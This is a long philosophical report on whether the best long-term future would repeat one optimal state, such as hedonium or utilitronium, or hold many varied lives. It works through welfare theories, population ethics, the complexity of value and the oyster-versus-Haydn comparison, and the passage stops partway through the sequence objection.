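# Optimized Futures and Rich, Varied Ones: What the Best Long-Term Future Would Contain

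## What the dispute is about

A civilisation with sufficiently advanced technology might one day be able to turn most of the matter and energy within its reach into whatever it valued. Philosophers disagree about what it should then make. Some hold that it should find the most valuable state its resources could produce and repeat that state as many times as possible. Others hold that a world of many different goods and lives would be better, even if most of those lives fell a little short of the best one. The disagreement belongs to axiology, the study of which states of the world are better than which. (Philosophers also call a single theory on that subject an axiology.)

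As a simplified case, suppose a civilisation has enough resources for a trillion lives, and the best possible life scores 100 on some scale of how well a life goes. It could create a monoculture of a trillion exact copies of that life, for a total of 100 trillion. Or it could create a trillion lives that all differ from one another and score 95 on average, for a total of 95 trillion. Anyone who prefers the varied future has to say what makes up for the missing 5 trillion, while those who prefer the monoculture have to accept that every life after the first contains nothing new.

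### Why the choice became a practical one

Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz all considered the idea, now known as the principle of plenitude, that a perfect creator would want many forms of worthwhile life and not only the single best. But human societies never had to choose so directly between variety and welfare. The philosopher William MacAskill observes in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) that when institutions have tried to enforce uniformity, they have tended to make people worse off. Because variety and welfare went together, the question of which mattered more could remain theoretical.

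Digital minds would make the optimized future different from the rich, varied one. These would be conscious beings that run as computer processes, and nobody yet knows whether they are possible. If they are, MacAskill argues, their makers could search for the designs that yield the most welfare from a given amount of resources, then copy the best one exactly and run it in enormous numbers. If only total welfare counts, and one design yields even one per cent more welfare per unit of energy than its nearest rival, then every unit of energy should go to that design.

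The choice also depends on resources being limited, since a civilisation with unlimited resources could make both futures. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that there is a limit. Nothing travels faster than light, and on the standard account of cosmic expansion the matter that anyone can ever reach is finite. They put the mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings at about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms. Dividing by 70 kilograms per person, and ignoring the need for air, food and gravity, they get 4 × 10⁴⁰ people. Only about 6.5 per cent of that mass is ordinary matter, which would reduce the number to roughly 3 × 10³⁹. Both numbers are vast, but matter used for one kind of life is still unavailable for another.

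### What makes a life go well

Something has intrinsic value if it is valuable in itself, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it leads to. Money, for example, is valuable mainly for what it can buy. Both sides of the dispute can agree that variety has instrumental value, because a varied society explores and learns more. They disagree about whether variety also has intrinsic value. If it doesn't, a civilisation that had finished exploring and had found the best kind of life would have no further reason to keep the other kinds.

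Welfare, or well-being, is how well things go for a being. Roger Crisp's *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides theories of welfare into the usual three families.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, measured a pleasure mainly by its duration and intensity.

Desire theorists hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants. The simplest version adds up every satisfied desire. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to it by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving each morning, which another free dose always satisfies. The simple version implies that a person has reason to start taking the drug, because she would gain a satisfied desire every day. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to a person's desires about her life as a whole, or to the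 desires she would have if she knew all the relevant facts. John Rawls described a case that tests the second of these views, in which a brilliant Harvard mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her, and Crisp treats the disagreement as one that further argument cannot settle.

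Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Critics find this elitist. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which these things benefit someone only if they also please her or satisfy a desire.

These theories disagree much more about what a civilisation should copy than about whether it should copy anything. A hedonist who wants the greatest total pleasure would pick whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, and matter arranged to do this is usually called hedonium. A desire theorist who adds up satisfactions would pick minds with strong desires that are very easy to satisfy, which is Parfit's drug example on a cosmic scale. An objective list theorist would pick a life full of discovery and friendship, and could then fill the galaxy with exact copies of it, since each life can contain several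 goods even if all the lives are identical.

### From single lives to whole worlds

A theory of welfare gives a score for each life. Comparing worlds takes a further rule for combining the scores, and when the number of people varies the two simplest rules disagree. On the total view, one world is better than another if its sum of welfare is greater. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, illustrates this with two worlds:

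- World A has 100 people at welfare 10, so its total is 1,000.
- World B has 200 people at welfare 5, so its total is also 1,000.

The total view makes these worlds equally good. On the average view, the better world is the one with the higher average, and the same two worlds come apart:

- World A has an average of 10.
- World B has an average of 5, so it is worse.

The average view has few defenders among moral philosophers, partly because it can imply that adding miserable lives is better than adding good ones. If 100 people have welfare 10, adding one person in torment at minus 50 lowers the average to about 9.4, while adding 100 people with good lives at 8 lowers it to 9. On the average view, adding the person in torment is therefore better.

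The total view has a famous difficulty of its own, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. It implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Parfit's original wording, which Ryberg (2019) quotes in *Repugnant Conclusion*, starts from a population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life. If ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, the total is a trillion. If a life barely worth living has a welfare of 0.01, more than a hundred trillion such lives have a greater total, so on the total view theirs is the better world.

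Parfit found an argument that reaches the same conclusion without assuming the total view, so rejecting that view is not enough to avoid it. The argument starts with 100 people at welfare 10, then adds another 100 at 6 without affecting the first group. This does not seem to make the world worse, since the added people are glad to be alive. A world of 200 people all at 8.5 has higher total and average welfare than this enlarged world and is more equal, so it seems better. It follows that 200 people at 8.5 are better than 100 people at 10. Repeating these steps eventually leads to the conclusion that an enormous population of lives barely worth living is better still. Some philosophers take this as a reason to accept the conclusion, adding that our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable and that a life barely worth living is still worth living.

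The Repugnant Conclusion and the monoculture are different problems. In the Repugnant Conclusion, a great number of people makes up for a low quality of life. The complaint about the monoculture is that all the lives are the same, even if every one is magnificent. A world of barely good lives could in principle contain endless different ones. Both problems arise because the rule for combining lives depends only on their number and their welfare. Replacing a trillion identical lives at welfare 95 with a trillion different lives at welfare 95 changes neither the total nor the average. In the Forethought draft, MacAskill also suspects that people's reactions mix the two problems. Parfit pictured the lives barely worth living as a diet of muzak and potatoes, and part of what repels people may be the monotony.

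### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who object to a monoculture often appeal to the richness of human values, by which they may mean any of four claims.

- Value pluralism: several different things are intrinsically good, and none reduces to another.
- The value of variety: other things equal, a world with many kinds of good lives is better than one with a single kind repeated.
- Complexity of value: a few simple rules cannot capture what humans value.
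- Fragility of value: leaving out one part of human values could lose nearly all the value of a future.

Pluralism is a claim about what is good. A common challenge to it is that we want one good thing only for the sake of another, such as freedom because free people are happier. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, answers that this explanation works only while our power to produce happiness is limited. A little more freedom may make a person a little happier, but someone who cared only about happiness and could produce it directly would set brains to maximum happiness and leave freedom out. Anyone who thinks something would be missing from that outcome values freedom for its own sake.

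Even so, a pluralist need not accept the other three claims. She might think that pleasure and knowledge are the only goods, that each has a short definition, and that they trade off at a fixed rate and take about the same resources to produce. Her best future would then consist of copies of a single mind. Her values could be stated in a sentence, and if her successors ignored knowledge, little value would be lost, because the resources would go into pleasure instead.

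Someone who believes in only one good can still value variety, because variety concerns how goods add up across a world. A hedonist might say that only pleasure has value, but that a world with many kinds of pleasure is worth up to a tenth more than a world with the same amount of one kind. This rule is short, and a civilisation that overlooked the bonus would still get more than nine-tenths of the value. MacAskill's view gives variety a much larger role, so overlooking it would lose far more.

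The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, stated the claim that human values are complex in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that could produce a given description. According to MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), even an idealised version of human preferences would take a long program to write down. Yudkowsky illustrates this with someone trying to explain just one value, worthwhile happiness, to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After a correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and after another, a human in a simulated world. Each correction adds a fact that the earlier ones did not imply.

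This example shows that complexity does not require pluralism, since it involves only one good. A person could believe in that good alone, be content with endless copies of the happiest life, and still think that no short rule picks it out. She could also doubt that small errors are fatal, as the AI researcher Katja Grace does in *But exactly how complex and fragile*. Grace grants that a description of human flourishing, whether written by people or learned by a machine from examples, would probably not match human values exactly. But she compares the task to describing a face. A person writing a description may forget the nostrils, while a system that learns from many pictures makes smaller mistakes and mostly produces something that looks like a face.

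Human values could also be complex without the truth about what is good being complex. LessWrong's *Complexity of Value*, a wiki article on an online forum where much of this discussion took place, concedes that perhaps only some human values matter morally, and that those few might be simple. A hedonist can therefore agree that human wants are complex but deny that the best future has to satisfy all of them.

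Fragility is the claim that a small mistake in specifying what is valuable could lose most or all of the value. MIRI compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which does not reach somebody who is 90 per cent like the person you wanted. Yudkowsky's example is a 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness with 50 bytes missing, which might yield none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. He counts fragility as one component of complexity, while MIRI lists it as a separate thesis. Listing it separately is clearer, because something can be fragile without being complex, as a phone number is. For example, someone might hold that the only good is enjoyment of something real, and that neither enjoyment of an illusion nor joyless contact with reality is worth anything. This is a single good with a short definition, and they may be happy to see it copied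 without end. Yet a civilisation that pursued only enjoyment, or only contact with reality, could fill the universe with things they consider worthless.

The claims can still support one another. For example, if variety matters a great deal, then a goal that leaves it out is an example of fragility.

This report tests these claims on nine cases, each a thought experiment, theory or proposal in which repeating the best state and making many good things lead to different futures. It leaves out cases where variety simply makes people better off, since both sides would choose variety there. The first few cases are about whether one simple good could be enough, beginning with the proposal to fill the universe with pleasure. Later ones are about whether variety has value in itself and how a theory could count it, and the last is about how to divide the universe while the answer is still unknown.

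## The hedonium proposal: filling the universe with the most efficient pleasure

The hedonium proposal is that a civilisation should turn all the matter and energy it can reach into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Pleasure is the simplest thing a civilisation might choose to copy in this way. Most people dislike the prospect, and some of the writers who did most to develop the idea never recommended it. But the proposal follows from a few assumptions, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

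### Where the idea came from

The idea first circulated under the name utilitronium, by analogy with computronium, matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. PeerInfinity created an entry for it on the wiki of LessWrong (2010) in June of that year, and noted in the first version that the concept appeared in comments on the site but was hard to find elsewhere. PeerInfinity defined utilitronium as roughly homogeneous matter optimised for maximum utility, so its make-up depends on whose values it serves. For a machine that wants only paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips. According to the entry, no homogeneous arrangement of matter would be best for more complex values. That may be true of the matter inside a single mind, but a civilisation could still repeat one complicated life from galaxy to galaxy, making the universe as uniform on a large scale as one full of paperclips.

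A "utilitronium shockwave" would convert all matter into utilitronium as fast as possible, in a sphere expanding at nearly the speed of light. The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce discussed the idea in Facebook posts from 2012 and 2013, which appear in *Social Media Pre-2014* (2013). He presents it as a hidden implication of classical utilitarianism, which says we should produce the greatest total balance of pleasure over pain. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), Pearce argues that in an era of mature biotechnology, classical utilitarianism seems to require launching self-replicating probes to convert our galaxy, then the surrounding cluster, then the supercluster beyond. Classical utilitarians think pleasure in the distant future counts as much as pleasure today. So if the project is feasible, and uncertainty about its outcome is set aside, they ought to work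 towards it now even if it takes thousands of years.

The words hedonium and dolorium come from the researcher Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*. Hedonium is computronium that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium is its counterpart for pain. Shulman was not arguing that anyone should build either. He was asking how a hedonistic utilitarian should estimate the value of the future. Life on Earth uses a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy, and animal nervous systems use a smaller fraction still. Efficient computers could run software copies of those nervous systems on much less, and designers could then strip the software down to the features that generate pleasure or pain. If a civilisation spent even a modest share of a galaxy's resources in this way, the experiences of ordinary people and animals would be negligible in the total.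 The value of colonising the galaxy would then be roughly

(expected hedonium × H) − (expected dolorium × D),

where H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and D is the pain that dolorium yields per joule.

Shulman assumes by default that pleasure and pain can be produced equally efficiently (H = D). Humans do seem capable of pain more intense than any pleasure, but he attributes this to evolution. A deadly injury reduces an animal's number of offspring far more than one mating increases it, so stronger pain was useful. Someone designing for maximum pleasure would not face that constraint. In the comments, Gwern objected that many more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure might be harder to create and maintain. The reply was that evolution tied pain to damage and pleasure to good functioning, and artificial minds need not have that connection.

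Simon Knutsson also objected that hardware for producing pain might be easier to design and build than hardware for producing pleasure, even if both used energy equally efficiently. This matters for Shulman's optimism, which requires only that the future contain moderately more hedonium than dolorium. Another commenter thought the amounts of both might rise together, because rivals of a faction that wanted hedonium would have a reason to threaten it with dolorium. He also expected competition between colonists to favour those who used their resources to reproduce, which would leave little of either.

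*Hedonium*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, credits Shulman with the term and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for its definition. According to the entry, some writers use "utilitronium" to mean the same thing, while others use it for whatever a utilitarian thinks ultimately has value, such as satisfied preferences.

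### Why one design takes everything

Suppose a civilisation has R units of resources and a list of designs, each a kind of mind or experience that it can build in any quantity. Design 1 yields v₁ units of value per unit of resources, design 2 yields v₂, and so on, however many copies already exist. If the civilisation gives x₁ units to the first design, x₂ to the second and so on, the total value is

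V = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ, where x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = R.

Let v* be the highest yield on the list. Replacing every yield in the sum with v* cannot lower the total, so V cannot exceed v*R. V equals v*R only if every unit of resources goes to a design with yield v*. If only one design has that yield, maximizing V means giving it all the resources.

For example, suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each unit yields 1.00 of value when used for rich lives and 1.01 when used for minimal states of bliss. Using everything for rich lives gives a total of 100, an even split gives 100.5, and using everything for bliss gives 101. Each unit moved from rich lives to bliss adds 0.01, including the last, so the total is highest when no resources go to rich lives.

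As in MacAskill's example, the size of the advantage doesn't affect the allocation, so a tenfold edge would lead to the same result. If engineers then raised the yield of rich lives to 1.02, all 100 units should go back to rich lives. This is because value in this example is linear: it grows in proportion to resources. If the value of each kind of life instead grew with the square root of the resources spent on it, and bliss kept its one per cent edge, the best split would be about 49.5 units for rich lives and 50.5 for bliss.

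So far the argument does not depend on pleasure, and it applies just as well to an objective list theorist's best life. A hedonist's design would include seeing, remembering or talking to friends only if each led to enough pleasure to justify the energy it uses. The argument gives no reason to expect the most efficient design to include virtual people who learn skills and make art, though people who warm to the idea of a universe full of happy simulations often picture them.

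Someone who wants to resist the conclusion can deny any of these premises:

- The value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts. Some philosophers think that a second copy of a good life adds less than the first, or that a whole can be worth more or less than its parts.
- Only pleasure counts. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked without contact with reality, is a well-known challenge to this.
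- All pleasures and pains fit on one numerical scale.
- Each design has a constant yield, however much of it already exists.
- The minimal state really contains the pleasure that the calculation credits to it.
- A civilisation ought to produce the best outcome it can, even if this means destroying what is already there.
- It should spend all its resources according to a single moral theory, although it may be unsure which theory is true.

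The third premise is easy to overlook. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen observes that our intuitions about pleasure conflict. The pleasures of a warm bath and of solving a puzzle seem to be the same kind of thing, but also too different to compare. He thinks we can't give up either intuition, and reconciles them by arguing that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which all experiences vary. Two experiences can then differ in every other respect and still be comparable on that dimension.

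A common way of measuring pleasure does not support the calculation. The forum essay *Hedonium is AI alignment* argues that people should use AI to pack the universe as densely as possible with positive experience. It defines an experience's valence by asking which moments of life someone would rather live again and numbering them in that order. But this gives only a ranking. If someone prefers moment C to moment B and moment B to moment A, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 fit her preferences, and so do 1, 10 and 100. Two Bs are worth more than one C under the first set of numbers but much less under the second. Defenders therefore also need a way to measure how much better one moment is than another, and it would have to be very precise to establish a one per cent edge.

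### Why the best pleasure might be a faint one

The economist Philip Trammell argues in *The potatium shockwave* (2019) that maximising total pleasure could produce something much duller than the intense bliss the word hedonium suggests. His argument depends on convex costs, meaning that each further improvement in an experience takes more resources than the one before. Self-replicating robots spreading hedonium can either perfect the planet they are on or move to another and make the easier early improvements there. With convex costs, Trammell argues, maximising total welfare would lead them to create a mix of mediocre experiences rather than fully optimise every planet. The title presumably refers to the muzak and potatoes of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

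Suppose a team of robots takes one year to settle a planet and raise it to half its maximum welfare, and three more years to reach the maximum. If the maximum is 100, the team can spend four years producing either one planet with a welfare of 100 or four planets with a welfare of 50 each, for a total of 200.

Trammell adds that the result weakens if the robots have only a finite amount of time. Expansion then has diminishing returns, and it is generally better to bring planets closer to the maximum. One reason returns diminish is that if the settled region grows outwards at a steady speed, its volume grows with the cube of time. Ten more years after the first ten multiply the volume by eight, but ten more years after the first thousand add only about three per cent.

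A simpler model shows how the resources needed to create pleasure determine the best intensity. Suppose it takes F + w² units of resources to create a state of pleasure with intensity w. F is the fixed overhead of having a mind at all, and the w² term means that each added unit of intensity takes more resources than the last. Each unit of resources then produces w/(F + w²) units of pleasure. This is greatest when F + w² = 2w², so the best intensity is √F. The table shows what 10,000 units of resources would produce.

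| Overhead F | Intensity w | Cost of each state | Number of states | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 125 | 80 | 400 |
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 50 | 500 |
| 100 | 20 | 500 | 20 | 400 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 101 | 99 | 990 |

The more resources it takes just to run a mind, the better it is to make fewer minds and give each a stronger pleasure. This result assumes that each equal increase in intensity takes more resources than the last. If a pleasure of intensity w instead took F + w resources, where F is the fixed amount needed to run the mind, pleasure per unit of resources would keep rising with intensity, and the strongest possible pleasure would be best.

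In this model, convex costs change which state the civilisation copies, but it still copies only one. They also make the proposal harder to accept. Someone willing to give up the variety of human life for an ecstasy beyond anything people have felt might not give it up for an enormous number of identical, barely noticeable pleasures, which is what the total view would favour if overheads are low. That outcome combines the monoculture with something close to the Repugnant Conclusion.

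### The case for hedonium

Defenders of hedonism can start from how we know that anything is good. A person with a burning hand does not need a theory to know that her pain is bad, because its badness seems to be part of how it feels. Pleasure's goodness likewise seems to be part of how it feels. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette defends a similar view in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, arguing that we can observe pleasure's intrinsic goodness. By contrast, nobody experiences a whole universe, so nobody feels the value of its variety. We only judge that a varied universe is better, and our upbringing or evolution could have produced that judgement.

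Critics can reply that we observe only that pleasure feels good to the person having it. Concluding that more pleasure makes the universe better requires a further judgement, which seems no safer than the judgement that variety is good. Even if we know directly that pleasure is good, that doesn't show that nothing else is.

Another argument appeals to impartiality. Pearce imagines two slaveholders, Jane and Jill, in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his forum posts on HedWeb. Both want a comfortable life, and both know that their slaves want freedom even more strongly. Jane follows her own preference because it is the only one she can feel, while Jill frees her slaves. Pearce thinks Jane mistakes a limit on what she can experience for a fact about what matters. A defender of hedonium can say something similar about our attachment to human life. A mind that feels only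 bliss may be hard to imagine or care about, but its pleasure would be as real to it as ours is to us.

This is a good reason to count the pleasure of hedonium if hedonium exists, but a weaker reason to create it, since someone can give equal weight to everyone who exists without thinking she must create new beings. Jill's example also concerns preferences, and most existing beings would presumably prefer not to become hedonium.

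Defenders also doubt the intuition that a universe of hedonium would be bad. Shulman points out that our experience may mislead us about how intense a pleasure can be, since evolution never needed to produce the strongest one possible. Pearce adds that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, or regret losing their sense of self during it, and asks why anyone would want a much greater ecstasy to end. Our intuitions about numbers may be just as unreliable. A population of 10³⁹ minds is a billion times larger than one of 10³⁰, but the two feel much the same when we try to imagine them.

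The doubt about numbers can explain only part of the resistance. Suppose someone could create either one person with a rich and happy life or one device with one per cent more pleasure and nothing else. Many people would choose the person, even though no large number is involved. A defender of hedonium then has to claim that we underrate unfamiliar pleasures, but it is hard to tell whether someone who chooses the person is underrating the pleasure or valuing something else as well. LessWrong's entry on hedonium describes the same disagreement among people who think that an AI built to maximise happiness might fill the universe with hedonium. Some consider this a good outcome, while others take its badness as evidence that not everything we value reduces to happiness.

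### Whether a minimal state would feel anything

If hedonium were not conscious, a hedonist would have to agree that filling the universe with it would be a catastrophe. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Hedonium's semantic problem* (2015) argues that a very simple program is unlikely to be happy.

Armstrong begins with the crudest possible hedonium, a program that sets a variable called "My_happiness" to its maximum and repeats that it has ultimate happiness. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the unchanged program would apparently describe ultimate suffering. The label alone therefore cannot make the program happy. He argues that the symbols in a mind mean something only if they connect with the world, for example by helping the mind make accurate predictions, and relate to one another in ways that leave only one sensible interpretation.

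This means that even an ordinary happy thought takes a lot of computation. If the hedonium state involves building on the memory of an earlier joy, the program has to store many memories, retrieve them and use them, so that an outside observer who saw only the workings would conclude that they must be memory. Naming a component "memory" is not enough, because its makers could have given it any name. The program also has to carry out these operations each time it runs, because a pointer to a memory system that never operates is only another label.

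Copying creates further difficulties. Armstrong thinks a mind that expects its happiness to increase must be able to be surprised and to change its mind. If a program runs identically a trillion times, its expectations are always right or always wrong, and he doubts that they are still expectations. A mind might also think of itself as able to explore the space around it, but in a universe packed with copies there is nowhere to explore. He concludes that real happiness might require large, varied agents who interact and make choices. He would probably not object to making such agents as happy as possible, but he is not sure that hedonium would be the right name for them.

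If Armstrong is right, a hedonist has a reason to avoid exact copies that does not depend on variety being good in itself. His case against exact copies seems weaker than the rest of his argument, though. A life with some fulfilled hopes and some disappointed ones can be repeated exactly, and it is not clear why other copies should change what the hopes mean to the mind that has them.

One reply to Armstrong is that he explains what a mind needs to be intelligent or have meaningful thoughts, which may not be what it needs to feel pleasure. Some theories of consciousness require that information be available throughout a system and combined into a single present scene, but not that the system understand the world. An animal with a simple mind might be as happy as a person. Critics can also reply that we could wire human brains to feel constant pleasure and then copy whatever made them happy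 onto computers. Armstrong answers that if these people never used their memories or had any other experiences, it is unclear in what sense they would still be human. But a critic can accept this and still claim that they would feel pleasure.

In the cost model above, Armstrong is in effect arguing that the overhead F is large. If a mind that can remember, expect and choose takes 10,000 units to support, the best intensity is 100, so the efficient design would be a very happy, sophisticated mind. If the critics are right that simple minds are enough, F could be small and faint pleasures could be the most efficient.

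Even a little doubt about whether the minimal state would be conscious can reverse the earlier calculation. Suppose the rich life would certainly be conscious, but the minimal state has a chance p of feeling nothing. The expected yield of the minimal state is then 1.01 × (1 − p), which falls below 1.00 once p is greater than about one per cent. A larger advantage would outweigh much more doubt. If the minimal state yielded 1,000 per unit, its expected yield would be 10 even with a 99 per cent chance that it felt nothing. The case for hedonium under uncertainty therefore depends on the size of its advantage, which made no difference when the yields were certain. Shulman gives good reasons to think that computers could produce pleasure far more efficiently than human bodies do, but the relevant comparison is with rich digital minds, which would share most of those savings.

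### What would happen to existing people

Converting all accessible matter into hedonium would mean converting people and animals too. Pearce accepts that classical utilitarianism seems to require this, and suggests that the theory may therefore be a greater threat to intelligent life than negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. In the 2014 collection he adds that someone who expected an AI to improve itself very rapidly, and did not want to be converted, might regard classical utilitarians in AI research as a severe danger.

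A hedonist can reply that a hedonium universe would be the best outcome but that killing people to create it would be wrong. This position is coherent, and many moral theories forbid some ways of producing good results. But it gives up the sixth premise, and it would not protect things with no right to stay as they are, such as an empty galaxy that future people might have settled.

Pearce suggests a compromise in which the shockwave begins outside the region where people and their descendants live, leaving one or more inhabited regions surrounded by hedonium. He thinks few objectors would mind, just as most people today wouldn't care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the Moon. He also hopes that different kinds of utilitarians could agree on this, since most preference utilitarians, and those who care mainly about preventing suffering, would be indifferent to what happened to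 distant matter.

The compromise is easier to justify as a bargain than as a consequence of the total view. On that view the island is a small loss, because its matter could have produced more pleasure as hedonium. A classical utilitarian might still agree to the compromise to avoid a conflict that could leave no hedonium at all. But if she could win the conflict without losing much, her theory would give her no reason to leave the island alone.

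### Pearce's alternative: gradients of bliss

Pearce himself hopes for a different future, in which all life has what he calls gradients of bliss. Today people's moods move above and below a neutral point. Pearce wants to use biotechnology to raise the whole range, so that the worst moments of a future life would be better than the best moments of a present one. People would still have better and worse experiences, and learn from and respond to them, but nobody would suffer. He was still pursuing this wider project in January 2026, when he was using HedWeb (2026) to promote AI-written books about abolishing suffering.

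Pearce prefers gradients of bliss to uniform bliss partly because intelligence depends on telling good outcomes from bad ones. Someone who feels equally wonderful whatever happens has no signal to guide her. Pearce illustrates the problem with experiments that directly stimulate the brain's reward areas, because he thinks uniform reward is incompatible with critical insight. Minds that can still respond to events could also look after themselves and the universe around them indefinitely, while evolution would tend to select against anyone disposed to spend every hour in ecstasy.

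Gradients would also let people remain themselves. A person whose mood range had shifted upwards would keep most of her memories, values and attachments, but someone whose body had become utilitronium would intuitively no longer exist. Pearce is unsure whether this matters morally, or even whether the idea of an enduring self makes sense, but he thinks it helps explain why gradients attract some people while utilitronium appeals to almost no one. He thinks utilitronium could motivate only a rare kind of person who likes its simplicity.

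It is also uncertain whether minds could run on gradients of bliss. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* examines why evolution produced animals that feel both pleasure and pain, and its author remains very confused about the answer. If pain does something that a smaller pleasure cannot, such minds might not work. The author also thinks our robot descendants are unlikely to be altruistic enough to build them.

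Gradients would not satisfy someone who wants the greatest total pleasure. Suppose the most intense pleasure possible is 100 and a person on a gradient moves between 90 and 100, averaging 95. If both states took the same resources, uniform bliss would be better by 5 units per person. A total hedonist could accept a few minds on gradients to run the probes and repair the machinery, but only because that work was needed. Pearce can accept the loss more easily because he is a negative utilitarian, and a profile on HedWeb quotes his view that maximising "superhappiness" lacks the moral urgency of abolishing suffering. Once nobody suffers, his theory doesn't require the extra 5 units, and people are free to keep their memories, friendships and different kinds of happiness.

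## The oyster's life and the experience machine: simple pleasure against a rich life

Simple pleasure and a rich life can also conflict within a single life, where the question of how many people there should be doesn't arise. Philosophers have discussed the choice between them since Plato, usually with a shellfish as the example.

### The shellfish and the composer

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure as the good, whether he would want to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would need nothing else. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without intelligence, memory, knowledge or true beliefs. Protarchus would not know he was enjoying himself, remember past pleasures, or be able to work out how to have future ones. Socrates calls this the life of a mollusc, and Protarchus has no reply. Socrates also rejects a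 life of thought without any pleasure, and the two agree that a mixture is better than either alone.

Some of what Protarchus loses is pleasant, such as looking forward to things. But Socrates has already granted him the greatest pleasures, so a hedonist has to say that Protarchus loses nothing that matters.

J. M. E. McTaggart added the question of length in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927). He imagined a life full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure that lasts a million years, and an "oyster-like" life with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. Each hour of the second life has a small positive value, so if it goes on long enough, its total value exceeds that of the richer life. McTaggart expected some moralists to find this repugnant, but he saw no good reason to trust their reaction and accepted the conclusion.

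Crisp (1997) presents the comparison as a choice in his guidebook to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*. An angel offers a soul the life of either the composer Joseph Haydn or an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be successful and popular, and enjoy travel and field sports. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of someone floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, which will end at 77, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

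Suppose each year of Haydn's life is worth 1,000 units of welfare and each year of the oyster's is worth 0.01. Haydn's life is then worth 77,000 units, and the oyster's life overtakes it after 7.7 million years. In general, if Haydn's life is worth H and the oyster gains e each year, the oyster's life is better once it lasts longer than H/e years. Making Haydn happier, or the oyster's pleasure fainter, only delays this. Anyone who adds up welfare and agrees that the oyster's pleasure is worth something has to prefer the oyster's life if it is long enough.

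### Higher pleasures

Mill's best-known reply to critics who called hedonism a doctrine fit for pigs is that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He counts one pleasure as higher than another if people who know both would not give it up for any amount of the other that their nature allows.

Mill's test is hard to apply to Crisp's case, because nobody has lived both as Haydn and as an oyster. Mill's judges also consider only amounts of pleasure that a human being could have, and no human being could enjoy the oyster's pleasure for eight million years.

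It is also unclear how much the quality of pleasures affects the comparison. On one reading of Mill, quality and quantity trade off, as when someone chooses between a few bottles of good wine and many bottles of ordinary wine. On this reading, enough quantity still outweighs higher quality. If Haydn's pleasures count a million times more because of their quality, the oyster needs to live 7.7 trillion years instead of 7.7 million.

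On another reading, no amount of the lower pleasure can match the higher one. Critics then ask what makes the higher pleasure better. If it is more pleasant, it seems to belong on the same scale as the oyster's pleasure. If it is better because it is nobler, then nobility matters as well as pleasure, and Mill has given up hedonism. His defenders can answer that quality, like intensity, is part of what makes a pleasure good as a pleasure. That would keep him a hedonist, but he would still have to explain why no quantity of the lower pleasure can make up for its lower quality.

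### When no amount is enough

Philosophers call one good lexically superior to another when no amount of the lesser good can equal some amount of the greater. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same.

On the strong form of this theory, any amount of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower. Strangely, one more minute of a Haydn quartet would then be worth more than a thousand years of hot baths and good meals, if those are lower pleasures. If the theory also applies to risky choices, even a one-in-a-billion chance of that minute would be worth more than those thousand years.

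A weaker form requires only that some amount of the higher good, such as 77 years of it, is better than any amount of the lower. One way to get this result is to put a ceiling on what the lower good can contribute. For example, suppose n years of the oyster's pleasure are worth

50,000 × n / (n + 5,000,000).

The first year is worth about 0.01, as before. Five million years are worth 25,000, and no length of life reaches 50,000, so Haydn's life, at 77,000, is always better. But a year of pleasure then adds less the later it comes. After five million years, another year adds only a quarter as much as the first, even though the oyster feels exactly the same. A hedonist who thinks the value of a moment depends only on how it feels cannot accept this.

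In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), Parfit imagined choosing between a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, and a Drab Eternity, an endless life that is always barely worth living. Each day of the Drab Eternity adds the same small positive amount, so the sum is infinite. Parfit still thought the Century of Ecstasy would be better for him, because no number of drab days could be as good as the best things in life.

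### The sequence objection

Lexical superiority is easiest to accept when two lives are very different. The sequence objection connects them through lives that are nearly the same. Suppose the soul could have a life a tenth less good than Haydn's in each year but twice as long. That seems better. It could then have a life a tenth less good again, and twice as long again. With the numbers used above, the sequence looks like this:

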